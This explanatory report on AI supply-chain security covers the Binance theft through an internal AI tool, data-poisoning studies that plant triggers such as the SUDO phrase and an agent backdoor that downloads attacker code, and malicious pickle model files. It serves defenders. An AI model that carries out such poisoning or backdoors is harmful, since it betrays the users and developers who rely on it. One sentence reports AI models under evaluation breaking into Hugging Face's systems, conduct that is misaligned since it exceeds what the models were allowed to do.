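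Credentials can also be set to expire quickly. With what Kurtz and Krawiecka call just-in-time access, a program receives permission when a task begins and loses it when the task ends, leaving no standing credential to steal. At Binance, the deployment token was stored on an engineer's computer, and the theft came nine days after intruders took over that computer. A copied token that lasted an hour would have been useless by then. But intruders who still controlled the computer might have requested a new one in the engineer's name. Short lifetimes work better when each new credential requires something malicious code cannot supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

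A company can also require a second person's approval before a new program runs near its wallets. The Binance attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so they might have supplied both approvals themselves if the rule had only required any two members of the wallet team to agree. An approver from another department, using a device that the AI tool could not reach, would have been harder to impersonate.

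Staff at a busy exchange cannot approve every withdrawal by hand, but the signing service could hold back unusually large transfers or cap the total withdrawn per hour. These limits would delay some legitimate large customers.

The table below illustrates how permissions might look if the invented company also ran wallets. The settings are not Binance's.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
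| Identity behind the assistant's commands | One shared account for all users | The assistant's own identity, combined with that of the engineer asking |
| Computers the assistant can change | All 40 | Only the computer of the engineer asking |
| Deployment token | Stored on a laptop and valid for 90 days | Issued for one deployment after a touch on a security key, and valid for 15 minutes |
| Starting a program near the signing service | Any wallet engineer | A wallet engineer, with approval from another department |
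| Large transfers | Signed automatically | Held for a separate check above a set limit |

The cheapest control, which comes before any of these, is to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, recommended this in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. A disposable machine would probably have kept the September malware off the engineer's work computer, and the attackers would have needed another way to reach the AI tool.

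This depends on employees remembering, and a company can't easily enforce it. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting the developers' work.

Segal also points out that an employee who begins to suspect the coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies should promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

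### What Binance changed

Binance also rebuilt the affected wallet system, replaced the compromised devices and cancelled engineers' credentials and tokens. It added security scans of employees' computers and tightened risk controls on the wallet service, and it is spending more on AI that looks for unusual behaviour.

On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He announced further measures in Bangkok. Employees will have access only to the information their jobs require. Company devices will get sandboxes, isolated areas for running programs, which can raise an alert when they detect danger. Outside specialists will help run mock attacks that test whether staff can spot deception. The rules cover remote workers worldwide.

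*Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yi He also acknowledged the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. Binance already had a "zero-trust" framework for keeping departments separate, which it had adopted after a breach in 2019.

These changes resemble those in the table's "after" column, but the public descriptions are too general to show whether they would prevent a repeat. "Rebuilt access controls" could mean that each engineer can now reach only their own machine through the tool, or merely that Binance reset the old settings. The outside reviewers' findings could settle this if Binance publishes them. Ending access in every system took Binance a long time during the theft. Makhana Mornings suggests a drill that any company could run, in which it cancels one employee's account and checks whether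 access ends in every system the account could reach.

### The dispute over how much AI mattered

Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The rest was a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post. Security experts have spent years asking how attackers can use AI, but Segal thinks they have paid too little attention to how attackers can use the AI their victims have installed. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, though suggesting a free virtual machine does not promote that software.

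Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts more of the blame on AI. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain descriptions. According to Landymore, the engineer who installed the tampered Homebrew in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The headline is still an overstatement, because Binance caught that infection and replaced the computer, and the malware that led to the theft came from a job interview three months later. The June mistake did help the attackers choose their targets, but an advert for any other developer tool could have had the same result.

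Nguyen Le Thanh, who chairs Verichains, one of the firms reviewing Binance's security, is more worried about attackers' own use of AI. Thanh told Tuoi Tre News that AI can cut the time an intruder needs to move between systems from weeks to hours or minutes. That does not describe this case well, though it may be true in general, because the attackers took months and waited nine days after reaching the wallet team. AI systems can also break into networks themselves, as OpenAI models under evaluation did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nothing published so far indicates that an AI system broke into Binance this way.

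If the internal tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, conventional remote-support software with the same permissions might have been just as useful to the thieves. On that view, the problem was the permissions rather than the language model.

Yi He's remark about loosened permissions complicates this. An assistant is more useful when it can reach more systems, so a company in a hurry to adopt AI has a reason to grant it access that it would refuse an ordinary program. If Binance did this with the tool the attackers used, AI mattered a good deal because it changed what the company was willing to allow. The link is plausible, but EconoTimes does not connect the loosened permissions to the tool or the attack, and the changes may have concerned something else, such as which documents staff could read.

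### Salesloft Drift, where the tokens belonged to a vendor

Segal calls Binance the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. A breach in August 2025 nearly fit that description. It involved Drift, an AI chat assistant from the software company Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records, and Drift held access tokens for those accounts.

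Attackers stole the tokens and spent about ten days copying records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected. The attackers then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software, because the tokens were genuine.

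The Drift attackers presented the chatbot's tokens directly to Salesforce without needing to use the chatbot, so no safeguard in the model could have stopped them. The tokens, all from one vendor, also opened the records of hundreds of otherwise unconnected companies, whereas the internal tool at Binance helped the attackers move between employees of a single company.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which cut off access but did not recover the records already copied. Customers could have limited the loss by narrowing what each token allowed. A website assistant has to add potential buyers and perhaps look up existing ones, but it has little need to export years of support requests.

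## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

EchoLeak and the Binance theft both involved AI systems already in use. An attacker can also act earlier by planting documents where a model's developer will collect them as training data. If this works, the model has a backdoor before any customer installs it, and changing passwords or revoking tokens will not remove it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), at the time the largest experiment on how much poisoned text an attack requires. They found that 250 documents were enough for every size of model they trained, although the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest.

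### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

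The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless for reading its pages. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

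To measure the attack's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 extracts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and random tokens score very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while output without the trigger stayed normal.

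### Why a number matters more than a percentage

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
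| Documents needed to make up 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be safer, because few people could place 155,000 documents in a training set. If attackers need only a fixed number of documents, larger models take no more work to poison, and there are more places to put the documents because the developer collects text from more websites. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the earlier figure for a very large model, 250 documents would supply one in every 26 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues did not test a model anywhere near that size.

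They suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another plausible reason is that the clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from it to write normally after the trigger.

### Fine-tuning on a company's own records

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which many organisations do with their own records. In one test the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They also fitted an equation to these results, which implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that small changes in the data could produce a different equation.

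A hypothetical software company fine-tunes a support assistant on old tickets, each containing a customer's question and an employee's reply. A hostile customer could put a trigger phrase in a question but would not control the reply, and this kind of attack requires control of both. A contractor who answers tickets could write both by opening tickets under false names. The contractor creates 90 tickets in which the question contains an odd phrase and the reply promises a full refund.

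The contractor's tickets make up 0.9% of the dataset if the company has 10,000 tickets, and 0.09% if it has 100,000. If the company accepts datasets with up to 0.1% bad records, it allows ten bad tickets in the smaller dataset, which is too few for the attack, but 100 in the larger one, which is enough.

Spot checks also get weaker as the dataset grows. A supervisor who reads 500 random tickets has about a 1% chance of missing all 90 poisoned ones in the smaller dataset (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01) and about a 64% chance in the larger one (0.995⁹⁰ ≈ 0.64). A supervisor who finds one may also assume a generous colleague wrote it.

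The number 90 comes from a test of switching languages, and teaching a model to promise refunds could take more or fewer examples. The GPT-3.5-turbo tests needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on how strongly each example was allowed to change the model. The damage depends on the assistant's access. An assistant that can issue refunds will lose the company money, but if it only drafts replies, an employee may notice the odd promise before it is sent.

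### What the experiment leaves open

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faulty code or get around a model's safety training. Even the largest model tested, with 13 billion weights, is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Further training can weaken a backdoor. In one test by Souly and colleagues, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But those examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a company unaware of a backdoor would not know what to correct. General clean data also weakened a backdoor in Llama 3.1, but the success rate came close to zero only after 100,000 examples. Backdoors survived safety training in the experiments cited earlier, but those experiments used different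 models and methods, so how long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on how it was planted.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle, more so than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would collect one poisoned web page could make that page longer.

### How a web comment could reach a training set

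*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an attacker could overcome that obstacle by posting comments on other people's websites. The researchers searched about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. When software converted the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that one open developer uses to remove poor-quality text.

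Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers think is possible with automated posting. But 250 comments might not be enough, because the researchers' comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, and in a test this removed gibberish of the kind used in that experiment. About two-thirds of false claims written in normal language survived the rewriting.

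### Planting an action instead of gibberish

The harm is greater when the poisoned model runs an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

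When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The trigger was an ordinary type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the problem. The most effective documents stated the planted rule in ordinary technical prose, which is hard for a filter to detect.

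The 0.1% share used in this attack amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. In one training run per amount, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts with the full share and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Poisoning a model to take an action therefore seems to require many more documents than poisoning it to produce gibberish, though a 1.4% success rate could still matter for an agent with many users.

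The two 2026 studies had conflicting results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models after clean training. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it. The behaviours were different and no model in either study had more than 4 billion weights, so neither result can be safely applied to today's largest models.

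Hu and colleagues recommend controls on what the agent can do, because the agent still has to run the command, whatever the trigger is. A backdoored agent might do little damage if it is confined to an isolated machine or needs approval before it runs downloaded programs.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

In the 250-document experiment, adding clean data did little to weaken the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made the poison work.

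Researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

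Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael. Nothing in these examples links German to the name rather than the task, and a model trained only on them connects German mostly with the task. The clean examples have the same task without the name or the influence of the German instruction. Adding them rules out the task as the cause, which leaves the name.

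A simple equation describes the idea:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. The value q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned examples, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to make the model connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

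The experiments matched that last prediction. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect also appeared outside language models. A small program for reading handwritten digits learned a backdoor from 500 poisoned images much more strongly after the researchers added 9,000 clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and worked with small models, so the effect may be rare in practice. It still exposes a weakness in a common way of checking data. The software company in the earlier example might fine-tune a test model on the contractor's tickets alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own tickets. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be safer, although the testers would still need to come across the trigger.

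### Data that changes after someone checks it

A dataset that was clean when someone checked it can also be poisoned by the time someone else downloads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets whose makers distribute them as lists of web addresses because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the maker assembled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them, as described earlier.

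In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. In a test on their own copy, researchers replaced only 1,000 images and got the trained model to misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images, without sending any. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had poisoned the dataset this way and found none.

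Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because many developers train on copies that it makes twice a month. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and edit the article shortly before. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the copy will still contain it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though in practice limits on how fast people can edit would probably keep the figure lower. Wikipedia could prevent much of this by copying articles in random order, or by holding each copy for a day to include editors' corrections.

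Makers of image lists can stop this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. The user's software then discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their makers. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

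### What the 2025 guidance can catch

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom drew on this work in *AI Data Security* (2025), their guidance for organisations that use AI. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, and recommends ten practices, including encryption, access controls and secure deletion. The practices most relevant to poisoning are keeping provenance records, using hashes and digital signatures, and checking suppliers.

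A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who changed it. The agencies recommend storing these records in a log where people can add entries but not erase them. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, shows who approved a particular version of a dataset and reveals any later change.

These measures differ in what they can do about data that was already poisoned when an organisation or its supplier first collected it:

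| Practice | Effect on data poisoned at the source |
|---|---|
| Hash | None, because the hash matches the poisoned file |
| Digital signature | None, though it identifies who approved the file |
| Provenance record | Does not detect the poison, but helps to find other data from the same source |
| Supplier's certificate | Covers only problems the supplier knows about |
| Screening for unusual data | May catch gibberish, but is likely to miss ordinary prose |
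| Using only data that appears on many sites | Makes the attacker poison many sites instead of one |

Hashes and signatures would stop an attacker who bought an expired domain and replaced the images after the dataset's maker had hashed them, but they would not catch data that was poisoned from the start. The NSA acknowledges that text gathered directly from the web has no trusted original to hash. It advises organisations not to use such data for now if they lack the resources to check it. Few companies can follow that advice strictly, because the general models they buy have mostly been trained on web text.

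For those models, the agencies suggest asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer that had failed to detect poisoned data could honestly sign this. A description of how the developer filters its data, along with test results, would be more useful, and the agencies also ask for these where possible.

In the support-ticket example, provenance records would be more useful than hashes. If each reply were stored with its writer's login, the company could find one bad ticket, remove all the contractor's tickets, and fine-tune the assistant again from the original model. Without such records, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

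The NSA's guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, provided that the poisoned examples are few. The 250-document experiment, published five months later, cast doubt on this advice, because more than 20 times as much clean text gave no protection. The guidance proposes variations on existing records as one source of extra data, but Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that these might even help the attacker if they leave out the trigger.

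### Drift, which needs no attacker

Drift can make a model less accurate even if nobody has tampered with its training data. Suppose the software company launches a new product. Customers ask about features missing from the old tickets, and the assistant's answers get worse over the following weeks. Checking provenance records and signatures would not reveal the problem, because the old data is outdated but unaltered.

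According to NSA guidance, slow decline suggests drift, and a sudden, large change suggests an attacker. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong in both directions. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would disrupt a model overnight without any attacker. A backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger. Telling an attack from an ordinary fault is harder in an industrial plant, where a false sensor reading can come from an intruder or a worn-out instrument.

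Operators usually correct drift by retraining the model regularly on recent data. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the model, and people have had the least time to check the newest records. The software company could hold new tickets for a few weeks before training on them, so that complaints and refund audits have time to expose false ones. But its assistant would then know less about the new product when customers ask about it most.

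## Tampered model files and what a signature can prove

Poisoned data corrupts a model during training. An attacker can also publish a malicious model file and wait for someone to download it. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such files to Hugging Face, which hosts about two million models. Each contained code that connected the user's computer to an attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either file as unsafe.

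ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way, which is probably why the scanner, Picklescan, missed them. Both files also broke off just after the malicious code, so the company tested whether damage alone could hide code from the scanner. It made a harmless file that wrote a short text to disk when loaded, and a copy with a fault near the end. Picklescan warned about the intact file but reported only an error for the damaged one. It checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas the loading software runs each instruction as it reaches it, so the code in the damaged file had already run when the software hit the fault.

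Hugging Face removed the two models within a day and changed Picklescan. The models look like a trial run, since they did not imitate a popular model and were compressed in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open. ReversingLabs reported no victims. Other attackers have gone further, uploading PyTorch files to Hugging Face that downloaded remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer, according to Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*. Researchers had already found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, according to Smith and Ingram.

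### How loading a model can run code

To save a model, software turns objects in memory into a file from which it can later rebuild them. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Some of them import and run a function, because complicated objects may need their own code to rebuild them. An attacker can use the same kind of instruction to run a function that gives commands to the operating system. This does not require a flaw in the software, because pickle's designers meant it to run functions.

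The attacker's code runs as part of the user's program. Operating systems generally grant access by account, so the code can read any files, saved passwords and access tokens available to the user's account and use the same network connections. A data scientist's account may hold credentials for company databases and cloud storage. The attack works even if the user never asks the model a question. As with the tampered copy of Homebrew in the Binance case, the harm begins when a developer runs something that looks like an ordinary tool.

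Some repositories carry a second risk outside the weights file. New models can have unusual designs that standard software cannot run, so their developers publish Python code along with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. The code runs with the user's permissions, but only if the user turns on a setting to trust it. The researchers tried several scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because the scanners mainly inspect saved model files.

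### How common the unsafe formats are

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, defined as those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, contained pickle files in March 2025. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of them also offered a safer format, so this figure does not show how many people loaded a pickle file. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle files. Nearly all of these files are harmless, but users cannot easily tell which ones are harmful.

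Warnings do not stop people from using suspect files. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and searched for their names in public code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in 5,040 software projects. The model mentioned most often was a test model that Hugging Face had made. The next was a model that classifies text as positive or negative, which had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to a safer format.

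A flagged model may be vulnerable without being malicious, and a project can mention a model without loading it. More worryingly, Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code around model loading in 1,156 Python files and found none in which the code checked where a model came from or made it safe. Some companies may do these checks in a separate system, which the search would have missed.

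### What scanners and safer loaders catch

A scanner inspects a file and warns about anything suspicious. A restricted loader opens the file but runs only functions on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. One of the loaders, PickleBall, was their own. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model to identify the functions a genuine model of that type needs.

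| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions known to be dangerous | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for certain system requests | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permits a short, fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that the model's library needs | 0 | 51 |

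The loaders did better on malicious files because their designers only had to list what a model needs, while a scanner's designers have to anticipate what an attacker might use. Five of the files ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. The scanners may also do worse in practice than in this test. Earlier scanners had found all but two of the malicious models, so the sample probably contains too few that are hard to detect.

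Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when malicious files are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 models, of which ten are malicious. At ModelScan's rates in the test, the company would get about nine correct warnings and 630 false ones.

A restricted loader blocks some legitimate models. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's loader would block. Some software libraries turn the protection off so that their users' models will load. PickleBall blocked fewer harmless models, but an attacker might still do damage by combining functions it permits, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

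Protections labeled safe or secure can also fail. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a model-sharing tool that its developers present as secure. Both describe a model in a data format instead of pickle, but their software turns the description back into working code. A member of Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The paper reports six flaws that let a file run an attacker's commands, which the developers have since fixed.

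The researchers also uploaded their test attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission. The site labeled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It also labeled harmless Keras models that contained a small custom function "Unsafe". In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a misleading label can make people less careful.

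### Weights that load safely and misbehave

Suppose an insurer downloads a model that reads claim letters and gives each a fraud score. An employee loads it on a laptop that stores the password to the claims database. If the model file contains malicious code, the attacker can use that password to copy the database, even if the model's fraud scores are accurate.

Suppose the file contains only numbers and loads normally. The model scores ordinary letters well but gives a very low fraud score to any letter containing a certain odd phrase. The attacker never gets into the laptop. The damage depends on how the insurer uses the score. If it automatically pays every claim with a low score, the attacker can get fraudulent claims paid by mailing letters that contain the phrase.

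A virus scanner can find the first problem because it looks for instructions or for sequences of bytes that match known malware. The backdoored weights contain neither, only ordinary numbers in an ordinary arrangement. The planted behaviour comes from millions or billions of these numbers acting together, so no single value is forbidden. A change in the weights doesn't reveal tampering either, because training on genuine letters would also have changed them. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoored weights from the threats PickleBall is meant to stop.

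Two kinds of attack blur this distinction. In one, the attacker builds a trigger into the model's structure as an extra operation alongside the weights. Scanners can flag some of these triggers. In the other, the attacker hides pieces of malware in the weights, where antivirus software may not look, and other code later reassembles and runs them.

Nearly all known malicious models attack the computer that loads them. One reason may be that such an attack benefits the attacker immediately, while a backdoor is useful only if the victim deploys the model. But scanners can detect malicious code and not backdoored weights, so the shortage of known backdoors is weak evidence that they are rare.

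### Safer formats, hashes and signatures

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers both problems in its guidance on AI supply chains, which it expanded in March 2026 with NCSC-NZ and agencies from six other countries. It advises organisations to use file formats that cannot run code, and says such formats rarely have significant downsides. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, is the best-known example. It stores the weights as plain numbers, and independent auditors have reviewed it.

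If the insurer had accepted only SafeTensors files, the malicious code could not have run on the employee's laptop through the weights file. The rule would not cover Python code published with the weights, or stop the backdoored model from scoring letters incorrectly. Converting an old pickle file also requires loading it first, ideally on an isolated machine, and the conversion preserves any backdoor.

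The insurer can compute a model's hash when it approves the model and check it each time the model starts, to detect whether an intruder has swapped the file. A hash is less useful during download. If the insurer copies it from the same web page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a private key released the weights and that nobody has changed them since. This helps when an attacker takes over a trusted developer's Hugging Face account but the signing key is stored elsewhere, because the attacker can upload a new file but cannot sign it with that key.

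The signature does not show how the weights behave. A stranger can sign a backdoored fraud model as easily as a clean one, and a reputable developer may unknowingly sign one trained on poisoned data. The insurer would at least know whose model it was, and could stop using that developer's other models if someone discovered the backdoor.

### Component lists and isolated loading

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. It can include the original model, the sources of training data, the supporting software and known limitations. Its accuracy depends on the supplier who wrote it, and it is not a test of the system.

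Complete lists of the models in each product are most useful after a database flags a model, because the company can then look up which products use that model or a fine-tuned descendant. Without these lists, employees would have to search by name, and a descendant usually has a different name. Nguyen and colleagues found 57 flagged models whose parent model was also flagged. The guidance recommends keeping a register of the exact versions the organisation has tested and approved, which would also give the insurer a place to store its hashes.

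A company can load an unfamiliar model for the first time on an isolated computer with no credentials and no internet connection. Malicious code may still run, but it cannot steal a database password or contact the attacker. Monitoring software can record what the file tries to do. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) used a tool of this kind, RE-MOAT, on PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious.

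A first run without visible problems does not prove that a model file is safe, because malicious code can wait for a certain date or check whether it is on a test machine. Isolating the model in daily use therefore protects the insurer more than a test run does. A fraud scorer only needs to receive a letter and return a number, so the insurer can block its access to other files and the internet, although a tampered model could still return the wrong number.

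### Looking for a backdoor

The first remedy is a behavioural test, in which the insurer runs the model on thousands of old claims whose outcomes it knows. Good results show that the model works on similar claims, and repeating the test later can reveal drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the old claims too.

Such tests are unlikely to find a trigger. If the trigger is two particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. A tester who tried a million pairs at random would have a 0.04% chance of including the right one. An attacker can make detection even harder by requiring two triggers at once, such as a company's name and an unusual string of characters.

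Comparing two models' outputs improves the chances of detecting a backdoor without guessing its trigger. The insurer could score each letter with a second model from another developer and send large disagreements to an employee. The guidance describes this approach as expensive for low-risk uses. It also fails if both models were derived from the same backdoored model.

Scans for backdoors examine a model's weights or the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers look for patterns they would not expect from ordinary training, or try to identify which parts of the model cause a particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that such methods can often detect backdoors that behavioural tests miss. The scans are also expensive for very large models, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade a known method, so a clean result shows only that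 a particular method found nothing. A customer who uses a model through a cloud service usually cannot run these scans, because the provider keeps the weights.

A company can also alter a model to try to disrupt anything hidden in it. The Australian guidance suggests fine-tuning it, compressing it or removing some of its weights, which often reduces performance. These changes may disrupt malware hidden in the weights more reliably than they disrupt backdoors, since backdoors have survived fine-tuning in experiments. The publisher's signature also won't be valid for the altered file, so the company has to test, hash and sign its own version.

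### Four approaches to integrity and their limits

Banerjee and Aarne's report for the US government focuses on the most advanced models. They propose four approaches, all of which they consider underdeveloped.

Infrastructure security protects the computers on which a developer trains and runs a model. It includes requiring several people to approve each release and regularly checking that the running model's hash matches that of the approved one. These checks are harder during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. A developer could save every intermediate version, but that would take an enormous amount of storage.

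Data auditing means tracing and filtering training data. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a training set of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 287,000 poisoned tokens (roughly the amount in the 250-document experiment) are enough for a backdoor, an attacker could get enough past the filter by planting 287 million, only 0.0003% of the total. The calculation applies the experiment's result to a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also assumes that the filter misses documents independently of one another, which is as doubtful here as it was for email filters.

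The third approach, model auditing, covers the behavioural tests and backdoor scans. Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests alone inadequate for national security and want developers to run both throughout training. They are less worried about someone editing weights directly, because a developer can detect crude edits by comparing saved versions of the model. The insurer cannot do this with a model downloaded from a stranger, because it has no earlier versions to compare.

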